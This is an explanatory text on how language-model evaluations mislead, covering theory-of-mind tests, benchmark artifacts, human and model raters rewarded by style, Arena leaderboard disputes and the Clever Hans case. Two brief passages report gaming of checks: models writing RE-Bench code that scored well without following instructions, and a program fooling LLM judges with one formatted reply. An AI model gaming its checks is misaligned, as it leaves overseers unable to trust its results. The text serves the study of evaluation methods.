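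A single score can understate or overstate a model's ability. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people on a range of social tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people at understanding false beliefs and indirect requests but did poorly at spotting faux pas, remarks that hurt someone without the speaker realising it. LLaMA2 beat people at spotting faux pas. Follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4's score understated its ability, because it could make the right inference but tended not to commit to it. LLaMA2 may have scored well simply because it tended to assume that speakers were ignorant.

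### Knowing what Sam thinks and using it

A child who says that Sam expects chocolate can normally also predict that Sam will be surprised by the popcorn. Models sometimes get the first right but not the second. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that on a test called SimpleToM, a Llama model correctly identified characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted or judged their behaviour only 27.5% of the time. Across models, the gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points.

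The same models had gaps of less than 9 points on another test, and on a third, Qwen did better on the questions that required it to use its knowledge. The large gap is therefore partly specific to SimpleToM. But a user who had seen only the 99.4% score would have had no reason to expect that gap.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that models may apply their ability to reason about beliefs only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem. It cites research in which models did better after a prompt had them consider the other party first. This explanation is reassuring for a developer who can change the prompt, but much less so for an ordinary user, who probably won't think to ask the model to do this.

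*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested for consistency instead of correct answers. A system with a working model of minds, even an odd one, should predict people's actions from the same beliefs and desires it would infer from those actions. GPT-4o's judgements came close to people's on a simple task, but it failed a logically equivalent one, and its predictions often did not fit its own inferences. GPT-4o is an old model, but researchers could apply the same check to newer ones without assuming that a machine's theory of mind resembles a human's.

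### Potemkin understanding

An exam can test only a few of the things a student should know, yet examiners trust it because people misunderstand in a limited number of ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the haiku, a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has 8 will make the same mistake when defining a haiku, writing one or judging someone else's, so one good question is enough to expose it.

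Mancoridis and colleagues call a smallest set of questions that does this a keystone. Let an interpretation *f* be a way of sorting all possible examples of a concept into right and wrong. Let *f\** be the correct interpretation and *F* the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if:

f belongs to F, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S → f = f\*

A set of exam questions can show that a person understands a concept if it rules out every way people misunderstand it. A model could answer all the same questions correctly and still misunderstand the concept in a way no person would, and so go wrong elsewhere. The researchers named this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it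 didn't.

To find out how often models can define a concept but fail to use it, researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They got 40% of the tasks wrong when producing an example, and 40% when editing one. When judging whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The researchers reported this rate as 55% because they doubled it so that guessing would count as 100%.

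A critical post on LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. The objection weakens the paper's argument considerably, because the researchers gave examples of mistakes they thought nobody who could define a concept correctly would make, but did not measure how often such people misuse the concept. The post also objects that the doubling exaggerates the results, and halves all the figures. Halving all of them goes too far, because the paper says the doubling applies only where a guess would be right half the time.

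Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the point about memorised definitions. They tried a stricter test that also required a model to judge several examples correctly, and found that passing it made the model only slightly more likely to get further examples right. The marking may explain some of the remaining errors. For the psychological concepts, the models judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether a post shows a particular bias.

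In a second experiment, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. The grades were wrong or inconsistent 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a minimum rate of misunderstanding, but one of their examples shows why the true rate may be lower. Claude had to say how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, and then rejected its own answer. Many people who know what a cousin is would also lose count of the generations.

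Reasoning models did better on one measure. When asked whether its own examples were valid, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time. But o3-mini was no better than GPT-4o at grading its own answers. All of these models are old now, so the rates are out of date, but it still matters that a correct definition, which is good evidence of understanding in a person, was much weaker evidence in these models than their users would have assumed.

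### Failures that users don't notice

People generalise from the successes and failures they notice, and some users notice far more failures than others. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) is a study of about 27,000 conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 to 2025. In it, "AI fluency" means a user's skill with AI. Language models labelled each conversation for the user's skill, any failures, and whether a failure was visible, meaning that the user gave some sign of it.

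| | Most skilled users | Least skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 64% | 24% |
| Share of those failures that were visible | 59% | 12% |
| Conversations with a visible failure | 38% | 3% |

The last row is the product of the other two. Skilled users had more failures, partly because they attempted harder tasks. Novices had fewer but didn't comment on most of them. In one case, the chatbot stated something false and the user thanked it. A novice who goes by visible failures would estimate that the chatbot fails in 3 conversations out of 100, when the real figure is 24. A skilled user's estimate would also be too low, but by less than half. Novices' impressions therefore come from a biased sample. That sample also consists mostly of simple tasks, so it is a poor guide to harder ones.

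Potts and Sudhof did not ask users what they believed, so this last step is an inference. Some people notice a bad answer and leave without objecting, so a user may have noticed a failure even if they didn't mark it. The link between skill and visible failures is also partly built into the method. The labelling model counted refining the chatbot's work as a sign of skill and passively accepting it as a sign of lacking skill, so a user who objected to a mistake both made the failure visible and looked more skilled. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty and conversation length, but those adjustments don't remove this overlap.

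### Whether better models solve the problem

As models become more reliable, wrong guesses about them should matter less. If a model succeeded at everything, anyone who generalised from one success would be right. There is some evidence of this trend. When both kinds of error were weighted equally, people's beliefs matched GPT-4's answers better than those of smaller models, and recent models pass most of the altered stories that GPT-3.5 failed.

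A model can become more reliable without its failures becoming easier to predict. Suppose a model fails at 20 tasks in 100 and its users foresee 10 of those failures. Its successor fails at 4, and they foresee 1. Users are better off, because the number of failures that surprise them falls from 10 to 3. But the share of failures that surprise them rises from half to three quarters. If they respond by giving the new model four times as many tasks, they will be surprised 12 times instead of 10.

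Researchers could test whether the mismatch is shrinking by repeating Vafa and colleagues' survey with several generations of models. Participants would use each model for a while, then decide which new questions to give it and estimate its chance of getting each one right. If the mismatch is shrinking, those estimates should separate right answers from wrong ones better for newer models than for older ones, giving a higher AUC. If the AUC stays flat while the models make fewer mistakes on the questions people give them, the models have improved without becoming easier to predict. The questions would have to include some that the newest model fails and some that people would never think to check, such as counting the loops in a picture.

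## How benchmarks and human raters reward the wrong thing

Professional testers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a method for scoring the answers. A large benchmark makes lucky guesses matter less, but size doesn't correct a flaw that thousands of items share.

### Clues left by the question writers

Many early benchmarks tested whether a system could tell if one sentence followed from another. To build one called SNLI, researchers showed paid online workers a photo caption and had them write three sentences: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The system then received the caption with one of these sentences and had to say which kind it was.

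In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave the test, without the captions, to a simple program that only tallied words and pairs of words. Nobody can work out whether a sentence is true of the photo without the caption, so the program should have scored no better than the 34% it would get by always giving the most common answer, but it scored 67%. On MultiNLI, a similar benchmark with more varied texts, it scored 52 to 54%, compared with 35% for always giving the most common answer.

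The program was using clues that the workers had left in the sentences they wrote. The workers apparently relied on a few quick recipes, some of which the instructions may have suggested. The example in the instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Kind of sentence | Example in the instructions | What workers often did |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely true | There are animals outdoors. | Replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" |
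| Possibly true | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Added a purpose, a cause or an adjective |
| Definitely false | The pets are sitting on a couch. | Wrote "nobody" or "no", or had someone sleeping |

Many of the photos showed dogs, which is probably why workers who needed a false sentence so often wrote about a cat. The word "cat" became a sign that a sentence was false. Length was also a clue, since the "possibly true" sentences tended to be longer. Each sentence is a fair test item by itself, and the clues appear only across the collection, so someone checking the items one at a time would probably miss them.

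Such clues make a right answer weaker evidence of understanding. Suppose a system that understands both sentences is right 90% of the time. A right answer is then about 2.6 times as likely from that system as from one that always gives the most common answer, but only about 1.3 times as likely as from one that uses the clues.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into easy ones, which the word-counting program had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93% on the easy SNLI items and 73% on the hard ones, and the researchers concluded that people had overestimated such models. The lower score is also an imperfect measure of ability, because the clues in the hard items pointed to a wrong answer. A model that used only those clues would have got almost all of the hard items wrong, so one that scored 73% must also have made considerable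 use of the captions.

The problem was common. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), programs that were given only one of the two sentences did better than always guessing the most common answer on six of ten natural language inference benchmarks.

### A near-human score that disappeared

In another benchmark, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, the test-taker reads a claim and a reason, then picks which of two statements connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. Guessing scores 50%, and people without training averaged 80%. Google's language model BERT scored 77% in its best run.

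Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted that BERT had the world knowledge such questions seem to need. They gave it only the two statements, without the claim or the reason, and it still reached 71%. The strongest clue they found was the word "not". When only one of the statements contained it, that statement was right 61% of the time. On the test items alone the figure was only 52%, so BERT must also have been using other clues.

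These clues probably also came from how people wrote the items. The writers needed pairs of similar statements with opposite consequences, and adding or removing "not" is an easy way to produce them.

Niven and Kao removed the clues by adding a copy of each item with the claim reversed, so that the wrong statement became the right one. For the claim that Google is a harmful monopoly, the right connecting statement is that all other search engines redirect to it. Every word in the statements then appears equally often in right and wrong answers, but the items are no harder for someone who follows the argument. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average to 50%.

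Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That is fair to say of BERT as they trained it, on 1,210 original items in which the clues predicted the right answer. Their result doesn't show what BERT might have learned from better examples.

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) reported that a simple model based on which words tend to follow each other did no better than guessing on the test items. The benchmark's developers took their results as a sign that nobody could solve the task just by looking at the words. But a more powerful model found clues that the simple one had missed. Developers who check for shortcuts only with weak models can therefore wrongly conclude that a benchmark has none.

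### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how carefully researchers build benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then checked these and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark.

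| What the researchers did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78% |
| Gave evidence that it measured this | 53% |
| Compared the results with human performance | 32% |
| Estimated uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were for concepts whose meaning people dispute, such as "harmlessness", so two benchmarks for the same concept can measure different things.

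Many rankings are hard to interpret because they are published without statistical analysis. If two models score 80% and 83% on 500 questions, the usual margin of error for the difference is about 5 points, so the difference could easily be luck. Comparing the models question by question would usually give a narrower margin, since both answered the same questions, but readers can't do this if the researchers publish only the totals.

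Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers define the ability they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose items that represent the whole task, and explain the limits of any items they reuse. They also recommend preparing for contamination, comparing models statistically, studying models' errors, and justifying the claim that the test measures what it is supposed to.

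The percentages are approximate because most papers had only one reviewer. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review may also have missed benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

### What human raters prefer

A fixed answer key is of little use for grading essays or advice, so developers also ask people which of two answers they prefer. These raters respond to many of the same cues that make ordinary users trust a fluent answer.

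In early 2023, several groups trained small, freely available models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the copies were almost as good as the original. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made their own copies from Meta's LLaMA models. About 70 online workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

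Automatic tests gave a different picture. The table compares LLaMA before and after the training with ChatGPT.

| | LLaMA | LLaMA trained on ChatGPT's answers | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list where ChatGPT wrote one | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Answers factual questions correctly (largest model) | 20% | 15% | 31% |

The copies had acquired ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. When the researchers asked one of them how a machine-learning method improved on an older one, it produced an introduction, a neat list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

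Still, the raters were partly right, because the original LLaMA models often failed to follow instructions and the training largely fixed this. The factual questions came from a separate test, so the scores don't show how many errors the raters missed in the answers they read. But anyone who took the ratings as a measure of knowledge would have greatly overestimated the copies.

Using a model as the judge does not solve the problem. GPT-4's ratings of the copies followed the same trends as the workers'. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a program fooled judges such as GPT-4 about 80% of the time by giving the same cleverly formatted reply to every question.

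Length also impresses people who are looking for errors. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues at the University of Aveiro in Portugal had three academics evaluate four chatbots in three rounds, with questions about recent events, then everyday problems, and finally things that did not exist. The evaluators tended to reward long answers with many references, even if the references were irrelevant. They also confused the criteria, for example by treating a lack of depth as a lack of correctness. The researchers found that the evaluators relied more on surface features such as length and references as the tasks became denser.

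One question in the last round was about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly said that the charter did not exist but then listed changes UNESCO had supposedly made, and none of the evaluators objected.

The evaluators belonged to the research team, and both the questions and the evaluation forms changed in every round. The study therefore can't separate the effect of denser tasks from the effects of new forms or fatigue. But it does show that even people looking for errors can overlook a list of changes to a document that doesn't exist.

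### How an arena turns votes into a ranking

The best-known ranking based on people's preferences comes from Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one.

Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. The site instead uses a method that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A computer finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes together. If the scores of models A and B are R(A) and R(B), then:

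P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

The number 400 only sets the scale, as it does in chess ratings.

| Difference in score | Expected share of votes for the higher-scoring model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 17 | 52% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |

The method can also compare models that voters never saw side by side. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should be 200 points above C and beat it about 76% of the time. This assumes that a single ranking fits all the votes, so it works less well if voters prefer A for programming and C for poetry.

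The scores measure what voters like, and this includes style. Statisticians can correct for a feature such as length by adding a term to the model, which is easiest to write using the logarithm of the odds:

log odds that A beats B = a − b + c × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)

Here *a* and *b* are the two models' scores on another scale, and *c* is how much voters favour length. The computer estimates all three from the votes, and it can also estimate how much voters favour headings, lists and bold type. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one writes more and wins 57% of the votes, which puts it 50 points ahead in the uncorrected ranking. If the votes as a whole show that the extra length explains this advantage, the corrected ranking will put the two models level. When the site's operators first published a ranking corrected for style, in August 2024, GPT-4o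 mini fell and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

This correction can go too far, because some questions need a long answer, and a model that supplies one deserves the votes. It also can't remove the effect of unmeasured features, such as a confident tone. Other corrections are easier to justify. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in one kind of comparison were found in 2026 to favour the answer on the left, so the operators added a term to cancel this out.

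### The dispute over private testing

A high place in the ranking brings publicity, so companies have a reason to aim for it. Willison (2025) quotes the ranking's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 it entered was customised for human preference.

Later in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made broader accusations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data from about 2 million comparisons. They said that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with freely available weights had shared 30%. The operators had quietly retired 205 of 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired. The researchers disclosed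 that several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Testing many versions can raise a company's best score even if the versions are identical, because every score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable, but four other models ranked between the two copies.

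If the scores of a company's versions form a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, then:

average gain from publishing the best of several versions = k × s

The multiplier *k* is about 1.5 for 10 versions, 1.9 for 20 and 2.2 for 50. A margin of error of 20 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10, so luck alone would add about 15 points to the best of 10 identical copies. Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from their simulations, about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require a standard deviation of about 65, far more than luck would produce at that margin.

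LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, made a similar objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the spread in the simulation was arbitrary, put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said fresh votes would then reduce that gain to zero. It added that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to any company. In its view, a large gain has to come from a better model, and a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

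The operators are right that fresh votes remove the luck, but the real differences that remain between versions are in what voters prefer. A company that tests 27 versions and releases the favourite may get a more accurate model or a more long-winded one, depending on whether voters reward accuracy or length.

Singh and colleagues also found that training a model on data from the site raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from the arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The operators replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and that a language model judges the answers, so the result doesn't show how much the training would improve a score based on human votes.

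Arena's rules from April 2026 still let companies test several unreleased versions privately. If a company releases one, Arena marks that version's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues recommended. It has not adopted their recommendations to set a fixed limit on private versions and to publish every version's score.

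Since June 2026 the site has also ranked AI agents by what happens while people use them, such as whether users download the files an agent makes. At first, two of these measures rewarded the wrong thing. One tracked how often an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so agents that made more mistakes had more chances to score. The other tracked how quickly an agent recovered after a command failed, so an agent whose commands never failed got no credit. The operators changed both measures in the autumn.

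### What flawed tests can still show

A flawed benchmark can still rank models correctly if the flaw raises all their scores by about the same amount. The three models that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 84.7%, 85.8% and 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, and 69.4%, 71.3% and 72.7% on the hard items. The order was the same in both cases, and also on MultiNLI, so a researcher would have picked the same model as the best of the three with or without the clues.

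This defence fails when the flaw helps some models much more than others. Raters scored the copies of ChatGPT close to the original, although the largest copy answered only half as many factual questions correctly as ChatGPT did. Agreement between two tests is reassuring only if they have different flaws. ArenaHard's scores have a 98.6% correlation with the arena's, but the model that marks ArenaHard's answers may favour the same style as the arena's voters.

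A benchmark can also support a narrow claim but not a broad one. Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judged it generally valid for measuring how well models do school mathematics, although contamination had probably raised its scores over time. They were more doubtful about using it to measure "logical reasoning", because they thought its developers should have explained how the problems relate to reasoning in general.

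Computers can now check the answers to many tasks, so a pleasant style doesn't affect the mark. Four fifths of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review scored at least some answers by looking for an exact match. Computers can also run a program to see whether it works, or check every step of a formal proof.

Fodor argued in early 2025 that even FrontierMath might not measure mathematical ability, because it marks only the final number, which a model might reach through superficial patterns. This was a reasonable worry about a single score. But models now also write complete proofs of new results, and a computer can check those proofs line by line, so superficial patterns can't explain their success in mathematics as a whole.

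An automatic check can still miss part of what a task requires. Fodor gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning assignments in which a program scores the code that models write. Several times, models produced code that scored well but did not follow the instructions. The benchmark's developers found these cases by inspecting the solutions and marked them incorrect.

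## How to build a test that fluent wording cannot pass

The person asking the questions can give away the answers, just as the test items can. Psychologists learned this from a horse called Hans. In 1904 his owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, showed him to visitors in a Berlin courtyard. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot. Asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten. He also seemed to read German, know the calendar and identify musical notes. Many observers ruled out fraud because von Osten charged no fee and Hans answered some people even when von Osten was away.

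### Clever Hans

Oskar Pfungst, a researcher at Berlin's Psychological Institute, investigated Hans that autumn with the institute's director, Carl Stumpf. His book *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), first published in German in 1907, describes how they removed one possible source of help at a time.

The investigators first tested whether Hans needed the questioner to know the answer. In one test, they held up number cards that only Hans could see. They alternated these trials with others in which the questioner knew the number, so that tiredness or a bad mood could not explain a difference. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum.

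| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans was evidently getting help from people, so the researchers fitted him with large blinders to find out whether he relied on sight. He was right in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. An earlier attempt with small blinders gave less clear results because Hans kept trying to peer round them. In 39 of those 108 trials, nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner, and he got 72% of them right. Von Osten counted these as trials without sight, so Hans seemed to be right about half the time without seeing anyone and appeared not to need his eyes.

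Pfungst eventually spotted the signal. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads slightly without knowing it, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by moving his own head on purpose to make Hans tap any number he liked.

A group of thirteen men, including a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, had examined Hans that September and found no tricks. Different members had watched different parts of von Osten's body, but they were looking for the kinds of signals that animal trainers use, and these movements were much smaller. Honest questioners also gave the signals without knowing it. A zoologist called Schillings, who had arrived as a sceptic, did so for months, and Pfungst noticed his own signals only after he had seen von Osten's.

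The September group had tried five questions in which von Osten did not know the number Hans was to work with. Hans did badly, but one questioner had given him a confusing instruction, which seemed to excuse some of the errors. Von Osten explained such failures by saying that Hans lost respect for people who did not know the answer. He also never tested Hans on anything he had not taught the horse. Pfungst thought Hans would have done just as well if asked for the logarithm of 1000, and a right answer would have been a warning that Hans was not working out the answers himself.

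When the questioner knew the answer, a horse that could read numbers and a horse that watched people's heads would both nearly always be right. The likelihood ratio for a right answer was therefore close to 1, so thousands of spectators could watch Hans succeed without learning whether he could read. When the questioner did not know the answer, a horse that watched heads was right 8% of the time. If a horse that could read would still be right 98% of the time, each right answer would multiply the odds that Hans could read by about 12.

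People who called Hans stupid were wrong too. He could not add, but he could see movements that an experienced circus manager had missed.

Chatbots can pick up similar help from a user's words. Someone who types "This clause doesn't apply to me, does it?" reveals the answer they hope for. Follow-up questions can also help. Hans could nearly always correct a mistake when asked how many units he was off by. Likewise, a chatbot that answers a yes-or-no question wrongly has only one other answer to give when the user asks, "Are you sure?"

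### A test about contract clauses

Suppose a tenants' advice office wants to know whether a chatbot can tell when a clause in a lease applies. The table lists the steps of a test and the error each step prevents.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| State the ability and what would count against it | Changing the claim to fit the result |
| Write new items | Mistaking a memorised answer for ability |
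| Make minimal pairs | Rewarding a habit, such as always saying yes |
| Run a baseline that lacks the ability | Overlooking clues in the items |
| Fix the marking key beforehand | Stretching the marks to fit the answers |
| Hide the source from markers | Marking a machine more kindly or harshly than a person |
| Vary the prompt before recording a failure | Mistaking a bad prompt for a lack of ability |
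| Repeat the runs | Mistaking good or bad luck for a stable result |
| Report every item | Letting a few chosen examples stand for the rest |

The office first writes down its claim that the chatbot, given a clause from an English-language lease and a short account of the facts, correctly says whether the clause applies. The claim does not cover whether the clause is lawful or what the tenant should do. Pfungst likewise decided beforehand that if Hans answered correctly when the questioner did not know the answer, he would accept that Hans could think and end the investigation.

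A lawyer then writes 50 new clauses, each with two sets of facts that differ in one detail. One clause might say that a tenant who gives less than 60 days' notice must pay a fee. In one version, the tenant gives notice on 1 March and leaves on 10 April, which is 40 days, so the clause applies. In the other, she leaves on 10 May, which is 70 days, so it does not. A fluent paragraph about notice periods would suit both versions, but to get both right the chatbot must answer yes to the first and no to the second. It gets each question in a new conversation, so that one answer cannot influence the other.

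The office gives credit only when both answers in a pair are right. The table shows why, using imaginary systems.

| How the system answers | Single questions right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Always says yes | 50% | 0% |
| Understands 60% of the pairs and says yes to the rest | 80% | 60% |
| Gets each question right 95% of the time, independently | 95% | 90% |

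A correct pair is no better than two separate correct answers as evidence that a system isn't guessing at random. Pairs help mainly to expose a biased system, like the one in the third row, whose 80% on single questions overstates its ability. Negative cases matter as much as positive ones. Hullman and colleagues, for example, reviewed research in which language models reproduced most of the effects found in people but also produced many that people had not shown.

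Minimal pairs can still contain clues. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2023) describes the Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2012 test built from such pairs. In one pair, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small or too large, and the system has to say what "it" refers to. The test's designers warned against sentences like one in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since the words "racecar" and "fast" already go together. Even so, more than 10% of the original items had this flaw. By 2020, models scored over 90%. Other researchers then removed the first half of each sentence, leaving only text like "because it's too large", and models still chose the right noun more often than chance.

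A similar baseline for the contract test is to give a system the facts without the clause. If it gets many more than 25% of the pairs right, it can often work out the answers from the facts alone. This could easily happen, because a tenant who plays the drums at 2 a.m. has probably broken a rule, and one who plays at 2 p.m. probably hasn't, whatever the lease says. The lawyer can fix this by writing some unusual clauses, such as one that bans drums only in the afternoon because the flat is above a recording studio. Giving the system the clause without the facts would be useless here, because the two versions would be identical. The problem is common enough that a 2024 paper, *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, examines how simple features can predict answers on language-model benchmarks.

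Two other lawyers also answer all 100 questions without seeing the key, and the author rewrites any pair they disagree on. Ivanova recommends testing people on the exact same items, because researchers often assume, without checking, that people would do well.

The marking key has to cover unclear answers too. The office lets the chatbot reason at any length but requires a yes or no on the last line, and marks only that line. It decides in advance that "probably yes" counts as yes and that "it depends" counts as wrong, because the facts of each case determine the answer. A program can then do the marking.

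If the office also wants to mark the chatbot's explanations, it should mix them with explanations by lawyers and edit them all to a similar length and layout, so that markers can't tell which are which. Using another language model as the marker would save time, but Ivanova warns that items that are hard for one model may also be hard for the other. She advises using a different kind of model and comparing its marks with people's on both easy and hard items.

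A poor prompt can hide an ability, so before the real test the office tries several prompts on ten practice pairs and keeps the best one. It does not use the 50 real pairs for this, because a prompt might score best on them by luck. Pfungst took a similar precaution with Hans, who at first worked reliably for only two people. He made friends with the horse before testing him, so that Hans's failures could not be blamed on a stranger asking the questions.

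### How to read the score

Suppose the chatbot gets both answers right in 40 of the 50 pairs. A system that guessed would do this less than once in a trillion attempts. The harder question is how well the chatbot would do on other pairs of the same kind. If *p* is the share of pairs it got right and *n* is the number of pairs, a common formula for a 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

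For 40 out of 50, this gives a range of about 67% to 89%. If the office had decided in advance that it needed a chatbot that gets at least 80% of such pairs right, it could have used the formula to work out what each score would mean.

| Pairs right out of 50 | Conclusion about the 80% standard |
|---|---|
| 46 or more | The chatbot meets it |
| 35 to 45 | The test cannot tell |
| 34 or fewer | The chatbot falls short |

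The chatbot clearly has some ability, but the office still doesn't know whether it has enough. With 200 pairs and the same 80% score, the range would narrow to about 74% to 85%, which would still be too wide to tell. Judging a system whose true rate is close to the required standard always takes many pairs.

Running the same 50 pairs several times helps less than writing new ones. If the office runs each pair *r* times, the uncertainty has two parts:

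variance of the score = (variation between pairs) / n + (variation between runs) / (n × r)

If the chatbot always gets the same 40 pairs right, repeating the test five times leaves the margin of error at about 11 percentage points. If it instead has an 80% chance of getting each pair right, five runs cut the margin to about 5 points. Users could learn which clauses the consistent chatbot gets wrong, but they would have to check everything from the other one.

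Reporting every item lets readers look for such patterns. The office might group the pairs by what they require, with these invented results:

| What the clause requires | Pairs right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one condition | 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% |
| Checking a condition and an exception | 13 of 15 | 62% to 96% |
| Following a reference to another clause | 8 of 15 | 30% to 75% |

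The groups are small, so the ranges are wide. But for someone whose lease is full of cross-references, the table is more useful than the overall 80%.

### Predicting success from what an item demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to 16,108 test items from 63 tasks. They wrote 18 scales for rating what an item demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science or an understanding of other people's minds. A language model rated every item on each scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more.

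The researchers gave the items to 15 models and estimated each model's ability on each scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. These separate estimates show weaknesses that a single average score would hide. For example, a model with an ability of 2 in reasoning and 4 in knowledge will probably fail an item that demands level 4 reasoning, even if the item needs very little knowledge.

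They then trained a simple program to predict whether a given model would answer an item correctly, based on the item's ratings and how hard its answer was to guess. The table gives the program's AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Items to predict | AUC |
|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 |
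| Any items, using only the model's average score | 0.50 |

The average score does no better than chance at predicting which items a system will get right, because it gives every item the same probability of success. The program's favourable predictions have a likelihood ratio of roughly 3.2 on familiar tasks and 2.2 on new benchmarks, which makes them useful for deciding which answers to check first but too weak to replace checking. Microsoft's article *ADeLe* reports that the method predicts performance with about 88% accuracy. That figure seems to be the AUC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which is not the share of predictions that were right.

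The models in this study are now old. The study also had few items difficult enough for the strongest models to fail, which made their failures harder to predict. On new benchmarks, the predictions got worse mainly for reasoning models, the kind most like current systems.

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures what its designers say it does. In 2026, the ADeLe Team, which developed the method, gave 9 of 14 benchmarks a validity score of 0%, including a set of questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Zhou and colleagues mark a benchmark down if it covers too narrow a range of difficulty or also demands other abilities, so a score of 0% does not mean that the LSAT questions require no reasoning.

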